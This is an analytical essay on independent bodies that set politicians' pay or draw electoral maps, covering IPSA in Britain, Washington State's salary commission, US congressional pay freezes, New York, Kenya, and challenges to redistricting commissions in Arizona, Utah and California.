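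Reformers have often hoped that commissions would send more moderate politicians to Congress. The political scientist Josh Ryan tested this and found little support for it, and he argues in *Evidence shows that the gerrymandering of district boundaries is not necessarily a cause of political polarisation* (2015) that independent commissions don't necessarily counteract polarisation. A fairer map may replace a Republican with a Democrat, or the reverse, without making either of them more moderate. The Senate has also polarised, although nobody redraws its boundaries. Some research on California did link maps drawn by legislators to greater polarisation, so the question is unsettled, but a state that adopts a commission mainly to get moderate representatives will probably be disappointed.

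### Minority representation and public trust

Ansolabehere and Kenny report that commissions have tended to draw maps with better opportunities for minority voters, but that the gains in racial fairness are small and often statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some commissions have failed badly, as federal courts found in Detroit and the Yakima Valley. The criteria for drawing maps probably matter more than who applies them. Stricter compactness rules, for example, can make it harder to draw a district where a scattered minority can elect its preferred candidate. Most of this evidence predates the *Callais* ruling on the Voting Rights Act, so it is a poor guide to the maps of 2031.

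Trust is the one outcome that a commission might improve without changing the map. Ryan Williamson and Florian Justwan reported in 2025 that people considered the process more legitimate and were more satisfied with the result when they knew that a commission, rather than a legislature, had drawn the map, even if the maps were identical. This supports the argument that losers accept an impartial decision more readily. But many Americans know little about how their state draws its districts, and people who have never heard of their commission have no reason to trust the map more because of it.

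## Pay bodies whose decisions are final

A pay body's record is easier to check than a redistricting commission's, because its decision is a single number that anyone can compare with other people's wages. Britain's Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA) sets the salaries of the 650 members of the House of Commons (MPs). MPs and ministers cannot reject its figure without passing a new law. A citizens' commission in Washington State has similar power over politicians' salaries, but voters can challenge its decisions.

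### From Commons votes to an outside authority

MPs first received a regular salary in 1911, and for most of the next century they set it themselves by a vote of the House. From the 1970s an advisory panel, the Review Body on Senior Salaries, recommended figures. According to IPSA's *MPs don't decide their own pay, we do* (2021), MPs rarely approved the recommendations, and their pay fell behind that of comparable public sector jobs. This account helps to justify IPSA's existence, but it fits Roger Sherman's worry in 1787 that legislators would pay themselves too little.

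MPs began to give up voting on their own pay before IPSA existed. *Outline of the current system of salaries for MPs* (2009), part of the official notes to the law that created IPSA, records that in January 2008 the government called it "inappropriate that MPs should vote on their own pay and pensions". That July, the Commons adopted a formula that raised MPs' pay each year in line with that of certain public sector workers. The review body worked out the percentage and sent it to the Speaker, who presides over the Commons. But the formula rested on a resolution of the House, so MPs could have dropped it with another vote.

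In May 2009 the Daily Telegraph published leaked records of MPs' expense claims, many of them for second homes. The public was furious, and a few MPs later went to prison for false claims. As IPSA's *MPs' pay facts* points out, the scandal wasn't directly about pay, but the system for setting pay changed completely after it. Parliament passed the *Parliamentary Standards Act 2009* that July, creating IPSA to run MPs' expenses. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gave IPSA the power to decide MPs' salaries too, from May 2011.

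### Who chooses the board

IPSA has a board of five. The Act requires one former senior judge, one qualified auditor and one former MP. Nobody else on the board may have been an MP in the previous five years. The Speaker selects candidates through open competition, with the agreement of the Speaker's Committee. The Commons then votes to ask the monarch to appoint them. Members serve for up to five years and can be reappointed once, for up to three more. Dismissing a member requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament.

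The Speaker's Committee has 11 seats, eight for MPs, including the Speaker, and three for people who have never sat in either House. It also reviews IPSA's budget and can change it if the spending looks inefficient, though the Act gives it no say over the salary figure. MPs therefore help to choose and fund the people who set their pay. In July 2026, the Commons approved a second term for IPSA's chair, Richard Lloyd (IPSA, 2026). Four months earlier, he had announced a 5 per cent pay rise for MPs. A chair who hopes for a second term has a reason not to anger the Commons, though there is no evidence of a bargain.

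The Act requires IPSA to review pay in the first year of each parliament and allows it to do so at other times. IPSA must consult the Review Body on Senior Salaries, the Treasury and representatives of the people affected, and publish an explanation of its decision. It may adopt a formula for later rises. It may also backdate a change, whereas the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution delays changes to congressional pay until after an election.

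### The 2015 rise and the pandemic freeze

IPSA began its first full review in 2012 with opinion polls, focus groups and citizens' juries. In December 2013 it proposed raising MPs' salaries from £67,060 to £74,000, just over 10 per cent, after the next election. It also planned to cut MPs' pensions, tighten their expenses and scrap resettlement payments of up to a year's salary for departing members. IPSA's *MPs’ pay & pensions* says the package would not cost taxpayers "a penny more".

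The leaders of the three main parties and much of the public spoke against the rise. After the May 2015 election, IPSA consulted again, asking whether there was new and compelling evidence against its plan. It decided that the economy had improved enough to go ahead, and backdated the increase to the day after the election. As a concession to public opinion, it tied later rises to average earnings in the public sector instead of the whole economy.

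The table compares MPs' pay with the median for full-time employees. The salaries come from IPSA, and the medians are Office for National Statistics figures, rounded to the nearest £100.

| Year | MP's salary | Median full-time pay | MP's salary as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | £65,738 | £25,900 | 2.54 |
| 2014 | £67,060 | £27,200 | 2.47 |
| 2015 | £74,000 | £27,600 | 2.68 |
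| 2020 | £81,932 | £31,500 | 2.60 |
| 2025 | £93,904 | £39,000 | 2.41 |

MPs' pay rose by 43 per cent between 2010 and 2025, while the median rose by about 51 per cent. If IPSA had skipped the 2015 adjustment and made the same percentage increases afterwards, the 2025 salary would have been only about £85,100, or 2.2 times the median. But the table overstates what MPs gained in 2015 because it leaves out the pension cuts.

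In late 2020, the official statistic showed public sector earnings up by 4.1 per cent. The formula would have raised each MP's pay by about £3,400 during the pandemic, while many of their constituents were losing their jobs. The London Economic reported that several MPs had vowed to refuse the money, although they had no power to stop the rise. That December, IPSA froze their pay for 2021–22.

Part of the difficulty was that average earnings cover only people in work, so the figure goes up if low-paid people lose their jobs, even if nobody gets a rise. In 2021 IPSA gave itself what it called "bounded discretion" to depart from the figure for three years. It used this discretion in 2024, when one-off payments to some public employees had distorted the average. Sky News' *MPs awarded pay rise to £91,346 by independent body* (2024) reports that IPSA instead matched the 5.5 per cent rise for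 senior civil servants.

### How IPSA reached £98,599

IPSA's consultation *Funding Democracy* (2025) proposed that it stop relying on one formula and instead decide pay every year after looking at wage settlements, earnings statistics, the economy and government pay policy. This would avoid following a misleading statistic, but it would also give MPs and their critics more to argue about and lobby over than an index does.

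IPSA also wanted members of the public to consider the question at length. It wrote to 10,000 households, and an outside organisation, New Citizen Project, recruited 23 people for a Citizens' Forum. They spent 18 hours in September 2025 learning about MPs' work and discussing how to fund it. IPSA's *Have your say on MPs' pay* (2025) reports that participants' opinions shifted significantly and that they concluded the level of pay was "mostly right". They recommended comparing MPs' pay with that of similar jobs and linking it to average household income. The Forum is better evidence of informed opinion than a quick poll, but 23 people is a small group, and IPSA's chair and chief executive were among the speakers listed in its report *What's Democracy Worth?*

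In March 2026, IPSA raised the salary by 5 per cent, from £93,904 to £98,599. Of that rise, 3.5 percentage points (about £3,290) were for living costs. The other 1.5 points (about £1,410) began a series of increases meant to bring the salary to roughly £110,000 by 2029, when the parliament is due to end.

The £110,000 came from benchmarking, in which an employer looks up the pay for jobs with similar responsibilities and decides where in that range its own job belongs. IPSA had last done this for MPs in 2013. Its chief executive, Karen Walker, told MPs in the Speaker's Committee for IPSA's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the jobs used for comparison included police superintendent, chief nurse, NHS consultant (a senior hospital doctor) and army colonel. IPSA also looked at elected politicians abroad.

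The answer depends heavily on which jobs MPs' pay is compared with. Democrat Online's *MPs’ pay to rise by 5% to £98,599 a year from April* (2026), which carries a BBC report, gives an average of £88,049 for senior managers in the civil service and a starting salary of £106,242 for NHS consultants. Matching the managers would have cut MPs' existing pay by 6 per cent, and matching the consultants would have raised it by 13 per cent. The choice of countries matters as much, since British MPs earned slightly more than those in France, Japan and New Zealand but less than those in Ireland, Germany and Canada.

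An MP's job is also unusual to benchmark because it requires no qualifications and parties rarely struggle to find candidates for seats they can win. Comparing its responsibilities with those of other jobs may show what pay seems fair, but not what pay is needed to attract good people. Teachers, carers and others who would get a pay rise by becoming an MP may see a salary of £98,599 very differently from a barrister who would take a cut.

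Benchmarking can also push pay up if several groups use each other as comparators. Suppose three jobs pay £90,000, £100,000 and £110,000, and anyone earning less than the average of the other two gets a rise to that average. The lowest salary rises to £105,000. The £100,000 salary is now below the average of the other two, so it rises to £107,500. This continues until all three jobs pay nearly £110,000, even though the work hasn't changed. IPSA's 13-year gap between benchmarking exercises makes such a spiral unlikely for MPs, but more frequent comparisons would increase the risk.

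Three annual rises of about 3.7 per cent would take the salary from £98,599 to IPSA's target of £110,000 by April 2029, so ordinary wage growth could account for most of that increase. The target is still 17 per cent higher than £93,904, the salary the Forum had thought mostly right. Wage growth by 2029 explains much of that gap, and IPSA's judgement about comparable jobs explains the rest.

Even the cost-of-living part involved judgement. IPSA chose 3.5 per cent, but it could have defended 3 per cent, the rate of inflation, or 3.3 per cent, the rise most NHS staff were getting.

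### Objections from staff and taxpayers

IPSA justified the increase partly by saying that MPs faced more abuse and intimidation and more complex casework (helping constituents with individual problems). MPs' staff replied that they do most of the casework and read most of the abuse. In PoliticsHome's *Parliamentary Staff Furious Over MPs Getting Bigger Pay Award* (2026), Lisa Gillmore of the GMB union asked why IPSA thought the cost of living was 1.5 per cent lower for staff than for MPs.

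IPSA had in fact awarded both groups 3.5 per cent for living costs. The benchmarking money for MPs went straight into their salaries, while the money for staff went into office budgets and higher pay bands. MPs employ their own staff, so they decide how to use most of the staff money, and they can opt out of passing on the 3.5 per cent. Walker said that IPSA had benchmarked staff pay four times since 2020, and that the starting salary for one grade of caseworker outside London had risen by 33 per cent. MPs' pay rose by 20 per cent over the same period. But a higher starting salary doesn't necessarily help people already in the job. Parallel Parliament's *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority and Members* (2026) gives the median pay of MPs' staff as only £30,900, with part-time workers counted at their actual pay.

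The TaxPayers' Alliance, which campaigns for lower public spending, said people would be "seething" at a rise above inflation while their own living standards fell. Its chief executive, John O'Connell, said MPs were "being rewarded for failure". City AM's *MPs’ salaries to hit £93,904 in April* reports that he had argued in 2025 for tying MPs' pay to GDP. That would give MPs a small stake in economic growth, but one backbencher has almost no effect on GDP, and a recession caused by events abroad would cut every MP's pay.

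IPSA's broader defence is that pay should let people from all financial backgrounds serve in Parliament, which was also the original reason for paying MPs in 1911. This is a good argument for paying them well, but it isn't enough to determine whether the right figure is £90,000 or £110,000. IPSA's announcement included no evidence that the larger sum would change who stands for election.

### Washington State's citizens

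Voters in Washington State took pay decisions away from politicians in the late 1980s. The Washington Citizens' Commission on Salaries for Elected Officials now sets salaries for legislators, judges and executive officials such as the governor. Most of its 17 unpaid members are registered voters drawn by lot, one from each congressional district, and the others come from fields such as law and human resources. No politician picks the members drawn by lot, whereas every member of IPSA's board needs the approval of the Commons.

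The members of the Washington Citizens' Commission on Salaries for Elected Officials meet every two years. State law requires them to base salaries on the duties of the office and to attract "citizens of the highest quality". According to a report on the commission's site, they need not give any raises, but they can't lower the salary of anyone in office. This stops them from punishing an official they dislike with a pay cut. But if they set a salary too high, they can only wait for inflation to erode it or for the official to leave.

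The commission's schedule becomes law without a vote in the legislature. Opponents can force a referendum by collecting enough signatures, and in 2025 they needed 154,455 by 13 May. A successful petition would have suspended the rises until voters accepted or rejected the whole schedule, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Barring a referendum, WA elected leaders will receive hefty pay hikes* (2025). Someone who objected only to legislators' pay would therefore have had to block the judges' rises too. The increases took effect on time.

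A legislator's salary rose from $61,997 to $67,688 in July 2025 and to $72,494 in July 2026, an increase of about 17 per cent. Thousands of state workers got raises of 3 per cent and then 2 per cent. Legislators had received 4 per cent and 3 per cent in the previous two years. The governor's pay rose by nearly 15 per cent, although the commissioners had earlier considered only 5 per cent, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Gov. Ferguson, AG Brown and lawmakers are up for pay raises*.

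Cornfield (2026), in *Washington governor, AG and state lawmakers get 7% pay hikes*, reports that current and former lawmakers from both parties had urged the commission to raise legislators' pay. Lieutenant Governor Denny Heck compared legislators to the board of directors of a state of eight million people. Senator Yasmin Trudeau argued that low pay kept out working parents and young adults. Their reasons may be sound, and a legislator still earns slightly less than the state's median wage of about $73,000. But the commission has the same difficulty as California's mapmakers, because the people who know the job best also gain from the decision.

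### Do final pay bodies restrain pay?

If legislators would overpay themselves, an independent body ought to set lower salaries. Britain's record is mixed. MPs' pay grew more slowly than median earnings from 2010 to 2025, and in 2021 IPSA overrode its formula to freeze pay. But the 2026 rise, to £98,599, brought MPs' pay back to about 2.5 times the 2025 median, close to the 2010 ratio.

IPSA looks generous compared with what MPs would have paid themselves, which is the more useful comparison. Before 2009, MPs repeatedly turned down rises that experts had recommended. Politicians still control the additional salaries of government ministers, and GB News' *'Rewarded for failure!' MPs to receive 2.8% pay rise* reports that these have been frozen since 2010. Ministers also receive an MP's salary, so the freeze costs them less than it would cost someone with no other pay. Even so, it is hard to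 imagine the Commons voting for a 10 per cent rise in 2015 when all three party leaders opposed it.

Legislators can also be rewarded through pensions and expenses, though. Channel 4's *How much are MPs paid*, a 2018 fact check, found that MPs' pay after inflation had peaked in 2009, so the old system had not left them poor. MPs also controlled their own allowances under that system, and members who were afraid to vote for a higher salary could allow themselves generous expenses that few people saw. IPSA controls pay, pensions and expenses together, so it can increase one and cut another in public, as it did in its 2013 package. It may have raised the visible salary while restraining the rest, but salary figures alone can't show how the total compares with what MPs received before.

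The recent awards in Washington are clear evidence that an independent body is not always frugal. Its members don't set their own salaries, but they also don't face voters who resent the cost. Such a body tends to pay what its members think the job deserves, which can be more than politicians would dare to give themselves.

### Do politicians escape the blame?

Critics of final pay bodies worry that politicians can collect a rise without defending it. When reporters asked about the 2025 increase, the prime minister's spokesman said he was "not aware that MPs can accept or reject pay rises". In Washington, The Herald told angry readers in an editorial that the rise was "not the doing of lawmakers". Both statements are accurate, but some of Washington's lawmakers had lobbied for the rise.

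The events of 2015 support the critics more strongly. Party leaders could oppose the rise while their MPs still received it. Parliament had created IPSA by statute and could have taken back the power to set pay by passing another. MPs left the law unchanged, and so accepted the system even if they objected to the amount.

Politicians still take plenty of blame for pay decisions they didn't make, although defenders of these bodies argue that they shouldn't. In 2026 the TaxPayers' Alliance directed its anger at MPs over a rise that IPSA had awarded. In the subtitle of *Who really sets MPs' pay* (2026), an interview with Lloyd, the Hansard Society tells listeners that they might be wrong about the answer. If many voters believe that MPs set their own pay, MPs are being held responsible for something they can't control, which is nearly the opposite of the problem critics describe. These are only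 scattered examples, and a survey of whom voters blame would be better evidence.

Blame also discouraged MPs from approving any pay rise, even a justified one, so it was a poor guide to the right salary. Losing that pressure matters most if nothing replaces it. Washington's design has an advantage here because its voters can suspend a pay schedule without removing any legislator, whereas British voters can respond to IPSA's consultations but cannot vote on its decision.

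## Pay bodies that legislators can refuse

British MPs and Washington State's legislators receive whatever their pay bodies decide. Elsewhere, legislators can turn an award down, under one of two rules. Under an approval rule, the award takes effect only if they vote for it, while under a rejection rule, it takes effect unless they vote against it, usually by a deadline. The choice of rule matters mainly when members want a rise but fear being seen to vote for one.

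### A rise that everyone wants and nobody will vote for

Suppose a pay rise is worth 10 points to each member of a legislature, but a member who goes on record in favour of it loses support worth 12 points. Members lose nothing by voting against it or staying silent.

| Rule | What members do | Result for each member |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | All vote no | No rise: 0 |
| Rejection, no vote held | Nothing | Rise: +10 |
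| Rejection, vote held before the deadline | All vote to reject | No rise: 0 |
| Rejection, vote held after the deadline | All vote to reject | Rise: +10 |

Under the approval rule, even a member with the deciding vote would lose 12 points by voting yes and gain only 10 from the rise, so every member votes no even though they all want it. If a yes vote lost a member only 6 points, the deciding member would vote yes, but each member would still prefer to leave the yes votes to colleagues.

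Under the rejection rule, the same members get the rise unless someone forces a vote in time. A late vote suits them best, because they receive the money and can truthfully say they voted against it. The rule therefore gives a lot of power to whoever controls the timetable.

### The federal salary commission

In 1967 Congress created the Commission on Executive, Legislative, and Judicial Salaries to recommend pay for top federal officials, including members of Congress. The commission reported to the President, who sent Congress his own recommendations. The Congressional Research Service's *Salaries of Members of Congress* (2025) reports three raises under this procedure, in 1969, 1977 and 1987, and three occasions when members got no raise.

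All three rises came under a rejection rule. Soon after the second, Congress switched to requiring a vote of approval, and the next award, in 1981, failed. Congress restored the rejection rule in 1985. Under that version, described in the notes to the U.S. Code (1997), the President's figures took effect unless Congress passed a joint resolution rejecting them within 30 days. Six awards are too few to prove much, and two of the three failures also happened under a rejection rule.

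The 1987 award followed the last row of the table. The Senate voted to block the rise and attached its resolution to a popular bill giving $50 million in emergency aid to homeless people. The Los Angeles Times' *House ‘Rejects’ Pay Raise but May Pocket It Anyway* quotes Representative David Obey's complaint about wealthy senators: "The richer the (lawmaker), the more pure his public speeches." The House also voted to reject the rise, but only after the deadline had passed, so members' pay went up by 16 per cent to $89,500.

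Two years later the leaders tried again with a much larger raise. The commission had proposed a salary of $135,000, an increase of about 51 per cent, and President Reagan endorsed it just before leaving office. The raise would take effect automatically in early February 1989. House Speaker Jim Wright privately promised members that he would delay any vote until after the deadline, as the Los Angeles Times' *Mitchell Endorses 50% Pay Raise for Congress* reported at the time.

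This time the plan was public knowledge. A Gallup poll in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) found that 82 per cent opposed the rise and 15 per cent favoured it, though only 20 per cent knew what members of Congress earned. Wright offered to cut the rise to 30 per cent and ban honorariums, the fees members collected for speeches, but the offer didn't save the plan. On 7 February, hours before the deadline, the House rejected the award by 380 votes to 48 and the Senate by 94 to 6, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pay Hike Killed in Decisive Votes*. President Bush signed the resolution the same day.

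Avoiding a vote on their pay hurt members politically in 1989, contrary to what the example above assumes. Craig James, a Florida Republican, said that taking the money without a vote would have been "an ethical atrocity". A rejection rule protects members much less once voters blame them for failing to vote.

Members nevertheless got most of the money by voting for it openly. In November 1989 the House approved a package that combined ethics rules with a 25 per cent rise due in January 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *House Approves Pay Raise and Ethics Package* put the eventual salary at about $124,330. Voting yes can evidently be less politically risky when members give something up in return and the largest part of the rise comes after an election.

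The resulting law, the Ethics Reform Act of 1989, replaced the old commission with a Citizens' Commission on Public Service and Compensation. The new commission's awards would need Congress's approval and could take effect only after the next election. It was supposed to start work in 1993 but has never met.

### The automatic rise that Congress keeps stopping

The Act also gave members an annual adjustment that needs no vote. *Legislative Branch Appropriations* (Brudnick, 2026) gives the formula as the yearly growth in private-sector wages minus half a percentage point. Those wages grew by 3.3 per cent in 2025, so the largest possible adjustment in January 2027 is 2.8 per cent, or $4,900. The adjustment also can't exceed the percentage rise in federal employees' base pay. Congress can block or change it by passing a law.

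This rejection rule has no deadline trick, and at first it worked roughly as the 1989 reformers might have hoped. Congress accepted 13 of the first 19 adjustments, up to January 2009, but none of the 17 since. The salary is still $174,000, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that inflation had cut its value by about 32 per cent by the end of 2024. If Congress had accepted every adjustment since 2009, the salary would have reached $221,600 in 2025.

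The freeze began during the recession, when some members of both parties didn't want a pay rise while unemployment was climbing. Party leaders added a line to a spending bill that blocked the rise, and similar lines have appeared in later bills, mostly without a separate vote. The rise is still automatic by law, but because the freeze is already in the bill, somebody must act in public to remove it for the rise to happen.

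Few attempts to lift the freeze get far. In 2024 the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor, blocked two that would have lifted it. Roll Call's *House appropriators approve legislative branch bill with GAO cuts* (2025) reports that Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican, and Steny Hoyer, a Maryland Democrat, each tried to lift it the next year in the House Appropriations Committee. The committee defeated Clyde's amendment on a voice vote, which leaves no record of how individuals voted.

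The closest attempt came in December 2024, when leaders left the freeze out of a bill to keep the government open. Elon Musk, then an adviser to the incoming president, attacked the bill, and a false claim spread that members' pay would rise by 40 per cent. The cap tied to federal employees' pay would have limited the rise to 1.7 per cent, or $3,000. The replacement bill kept the freeze. Musk later wrote that a rise "might make sense", according to Rogerson's *Their yearly pay fixed at $174,000* (2026).

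Some members have sued, arguing that each law blocking an adjustment changed their pay before an election had intervened, which the Twenty-Seventh Amendment forbids. In a 2024 opinion, Judge Eric Bruggink of the Court of Federal Claims remarked that an unsympathetic observer might call the predicament "of Congress' own making", but he let the suit proceed.

In May 2026 the judge ruled for the members on the main constitutional point. Roll Call's *Judge weighs in on lawmaker cost-of-living case* (2026) reports that he found the amendment covers decreases as well as increases, and that laws blocking the adjustments "vary" pay. He hasn't yet decided when an election counts as intervening, or whether the blocking laws were void or only took effect later. If the ruling stands, a freeze passed in December could no longer stop a raise due in January.

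The National Taxpayers Union's *Lawmakers Should Drop Back Pay Lawsuit to Protect Taxpayers* estimates that back pay for claims since 2018 could cost $69 million. It argues that Madison wrote the amendment to stop members enriching themselves, not to stop them showing restraint. That fairly describes his main worry, but the amendment's wording is broader. There is also a reason to delay refusals. A majority that can afford a pay freeze can impose it on colleagues who can't, as Obey complained in 1987.

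Bruggink also oversaw an earlier suit by federal judges, whose pay Congress had frozen along with its own. The judges won, and The Spokesman-Review reports that Bruggink and others at his level now earn about $75,000 more than most members of Congress. The suit illustrates Vermeule's point that judges routinely decide cases about judges' salaries.

The lawsuit is unlikely to raise anyone's pay in January 2027. In May the House was advancing a bill to block the adjustment again. President Trump also plans to freeze federal civilian pay for 2027. Congressman Steny Hoyer's *Congress Needs to Step Up to Ensure Affordability for Our Federal Employees* (2026) urged Congress to provide a 3.8 per cent rise instead. If the President's freeze covers base pay, the cap will hold members' adjustment at zero even if Congress does nothing.

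### New York's committee

New York's legislators had earned $79,500 a year since 1999. In 2018, they and the governor gave the question of legislative pay to a small committee. Its four active members were all current or former state or city comptrollers, the officials who audit public spending. That December, the committee raised the salary to $110,000 from January 2019, with further increases to $130,000 in 2021. In return, it limited legislators' outside earnings and abolished most of the extra payments for legislative committee posts.

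The award had the force of law unless a statute changed it by 1 January. Legislators had about three weeks to pass one, but they were out of session and did not return over the holidays to refuse their own rise.

A trial judge upheld the first rise but struck down the later ones, and he ruled that the committee had exceeded its mandate by limiting outside earnings. The challengers appealed because they wanted the whole arrangement voided. New York's constitution says that legislators' salaries must be "fixed by law", which they took to mean set by an ordinary bill that legislators vote on and the governor signs.

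The Court of Appeals disagreed in *Delgado v. State of New York* (2022). It held that the legislature could delegate the decision because legislators had made the basic policy choice themselves, told the committee what to consider and kept the power to override it. That power was therefore part of the justification for the delegation. But it is a weak check on a rise that legislators want, because they have only a few weeks in December to use it and a strong incentive not to.

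In 2022, a month after the ruling and after the November election, New York's legislators voted openly to raise their salary from $110,000 to $142,000. They did so without a committee, which they had thought they needed in 2018.

### Kenya's members of parliament

Kenya's legislators have no formal right to refuse the pay set for them. The 2010 constitution empowers a Salaries and Remuneration Commission to set the pay of all state officers, including members of parliament. Members have repeatedly tried to reject its decisions anyway, seeking higher pay, whereas Congress has refused raises.

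In 2013 the commission cut members' monthly salary from about 851,000 Kenyan shillings to about 532,000. Members voted that May to annul the decision, while protesters released pigs outside parliament. In a settlement that June, members accepted the lower salary and each got a car grant of 5 million shillings. Over a five-year term, the grant is worth about 83,000 shillings a month, or roughly a quarter of the cut.

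Members next tried to bypass the salaries commission. In 2019 the Parliamentary Service Commission, which runs parliament's administration and consists mostly of MPs, began paying each member a housing allowance of 250,000 shillings a month. The salaries commission sued. In *Salaries and Remuneration Commission v. Parliamentary Service Commission* (2020), the High Court held that the parliamentary commission had no power to award the allowance and ordered it to recover the money. Members may have turned from salaries to cars and housing because allowances attract less attention, as British MPs' expenses did before 2009.

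Public protests can also put pressure on pay decisions. In July 2024, after deadly protests against tax rises, the salaries commission suspended a pay increase that members were about to receive.

Kenyan members fought for higher pay and American members have turned down rises for 17 years, but both were arguably acting in their own interest. A rise increases a legislator's income but can hurt their chances of keeping the seat. Whether self-interest favours accepting it depends on how visible the decision is, how soon the next election comes and how much the member needs the money. Roger Sherman's fear that legislators would set their pay too low fits Congress since 2009 better than the usual fear of greed.

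### Does low pay change who runs?

Supporters of higher congressional pay say the freeze keeps out people without private wealth. Speaker Mike Johnson has warned of "less qualified people" running if pay keeps falling in real terms. Opponents reply that $174,000 is still nearly three times the median full-time salary.

The best evidence comes from places where pay changes for reasons unrelated to the candidates. Brazil caps local councillors' salaries according to a town's population, so councillors in towns just above a threshold can earn more than those in towns just below it. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used these jumps in *Motivating Politicians* (2009) and found that higher pay brought more competition for seats and better-educated councillors. Stefano Gagliarducci and Tommaso Nannicini, in *Do Better Paid Politicians Perform Better?* (2013), found that higher pay also attracted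 better-educated candidates for mayor in Italian towns. Both studies concern small local governments, and schooling is only a rough measure of who will govern well.

The results from the European Parliament were different. Until 2009, its members received the same salary as members of their national parliaments, so some earned ten times as much as others. A reform then gave them all equal pay. Raymond Fisman and colleagues, in *Labor Supply of Politicians* (2015), found that doubling a member's salary made them 23 percentage points more likely to run again. But higher pay also brought in members from less selective universities, and it had no clear effect on attendance. Higher pay attracts people with good alternatives, but also people who mainly want the money, and the balance can differ between parliaments.

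None of this tests the claim about wealth directly. Nicholas Carnes and Eric Hansen tested it in *Does Paying Politicians More Promote Economic Diversity in Legislatures?* (2016), using American state legislatures, whose pay ranges from $100 a year in New Hampshire to a full professional salary. Better-paid legislatures had no more members from working-class jobs and, if anything, slightly fewer. One likely reason is that a good salary also attracts lawyers and business owners, who can more easily raise money and take months off to campaign. States that pay well also differ in other ways, such as how long their legislatures sit, so the comparison can't rule out a benefit from higher pay.

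Congress's own pay freeze is a poor test because it applied to every ordinary member at once, leaving no comparable group whose pay kept rising. It may also affect whether members stay more than who runs for office. Most members keep a second home in or near Washington, and the expense grows every year while their salary stays frozen.

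## How politicians and voters take map-drawing back

Legislators can often refuse a pay award they dislike, but they can't refuse a map when a commission has the final say, so politicians who want a different map have targeted the commission itself. Vermeule predicted that they would undo any commission that turned out to be independent. They have since tried dismissal, lawsuits, repeal and a direct appeal to the voters.

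### Arizona's governor and legislature

Arizona's commission has five members. Legislative leaders pick two Democrats and two Republicans from a screened list, and those four choose a chair from outside both parties. In 2011 the chair, Colleen Mathis, sided with the Democrats on hiring a mapping firm that had worked for Barack Obama's campaign, and then on a draft congressional map under which Republicans expected to lose seats. On 1 November the office of Governor Jan Brewer, a Republican, dismissed her.

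The state constitution allows the governor to remove a commissioner only for substantial neglect of duty, gross misconduct or inability to do the job, and only if two-thirds of the state senate agrees. Republicans held 21 of the 30 senate seats, so the two-thirds requirement did not protect Mathis. The Arizona Supreme Court put her back in office 16 days after her removal, and explained in 2012 that nothing in the governor's letter amounted to substantial neglect or gross misconduct.

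The legislature then sued to take congressional districts away from the commission. The US Constitution gives each state's "Legislature" the power to regulate congressional elections, and Arizona's voters had created the commission without their legislature. In *Arizona State Legislature v. Arizona Independent Redistricting Commission* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld the commission by five votes to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg read "Legislature" to mean the state's whole lawmaking power, which in Arizona includes the voters' power to pass laws by initiative. Chief Justice John Roberts objected that it had taken a constitutional amendment to move the election of senators from state legislatures to the people, which would have been unnecessary if "Legislature" already included the people.

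If Arizona's legislators had won one more vote at the Supreme Court, California's use of a commission to draw congressional districts would also have been at risk, because voters had created that commission too. The Court left the ruling standing in *Moore v. Harper* (2023), but a precedent decided by one vote is less secure than one with a larger majority, and three of the five justices who ruled against Arizona's legislators have since left the Court.

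### Utah's repeal

Utah's commission had weaker legal protection. In November 2018 just over 50 per cent of voters approved Proposition 4, which set up an advisory commission and banned maps that unduly favoured a party. Utah's voters can pass ordinary laws by initiative but can't amend the state constitution that way, so the legislature could repeal the measure, and it did in 2020. The replacement law kept an advisory commission but dropped the ban. In 2021 legislators ignored the commission's advice and split Salt Lake County, where most of the state's Democrats live, among all four congressional districts, all of which Republicans then won.

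In July 2024 the Utah Supreme Court ruled unanimously that when voters pass a reform under their state constitutional right to "alter or reform" their government, legislators can't gut it unless they have a compelling reason and go no further than that reason requires. Within weeks the legislature put an amendment on the November ballot to regain the power to rewrite initiatives. The courts voided it before the election because the ballot summary misdescribed it and legislators hadn't published the text in newspapers as the constitution required.

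In August 2025 a district judge, Dianna Gibson, threw out the 2021 map. The legislature drew another, which she also rejected, and that November she adopted a map submitted by the plaintiffs rather than one drawn by the commission. The new map included a Democratic-leaning district around Salt Lake City, and a Democrat won it in 2026. The repeal had still let Republicans run in 2022 and 2024 on a map that the voters' law would have forbidden.

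### California's Proposition 50

California's commission is written into the state constitution, so the legislature can't change the commission's powers without a statewide vote. The state's Democrats decided in 2025 to hold such a vote.

They were responding to Texas, where Republicans set out to gain five US House seats after President Trump urged Republican states to redraw their districts mid-decade. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 50, Use of Legislative Congressional Redistricting Map Amendment (2025)* quotes Todd Hunter, a co-author of the Texas bill, as saying its goal was to "improve Republican political performance". He could say this openly because the US Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that federal courts can't strike down a map for being partisan.

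Ballotpedia's *Redistricting in California ahead of the 2026 elections* records that Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, warned in July that "two can play that game". According to Zoe Lofgren, the head of California's House Democrats, he also wrote to the governor of Texas and offered to stop if Texas did. Texas went ahead, and in August both states' legislatures passed their maps within about a day of each other. California's came from the firm of Paul Mitchell, the consultant who had drawn the OneSanJoaquin maps in 2011.

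Proposition 50 was a proposal to use this map instead of the commission's for the House elections of 2026, 2028 and 2030. The commission would draw congressional districts again in 2031. Its state legislative maps stayed in force, according to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. The amendment also included a statement of California's support for independent commissions nationwide and a call for Congress to require them.

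About half of the state's registered voters took part on 4 November 2025. The California Secretary of State's *Supplement to Statement of Vote* gives certified totals of 7,453,339 in favour (64.4 per cent) and 4,116,998 against (35.6 per cent). In Los Angeles County, 74 per cent voted in favour. In the rural northern counties of Lassen and Glenn, which lay in a Republican district that the new map turned Democratic, 80 and 70 per cent voted against.

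The campaigns raised $167.3 million, more than four times the total for the three earlier ballot measures to create, expand and abolish the commission. Supporters raised almost three times as much as opponents. Most of the opposition's money, $32.7 million, came from Charles Munger Jr., the physicist who had filed the 2010 measure to have the commission draw congressional districts. The official ballot title also described the change as a temporary response to Texas, which was the supporters' main argument.

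The day after the vote, California Republicans sued, claiming that the legislature had drawn districts by race to favour Hispanic voters, and the US Justice Department asked to join them. The state used the map in 2026 anyway.

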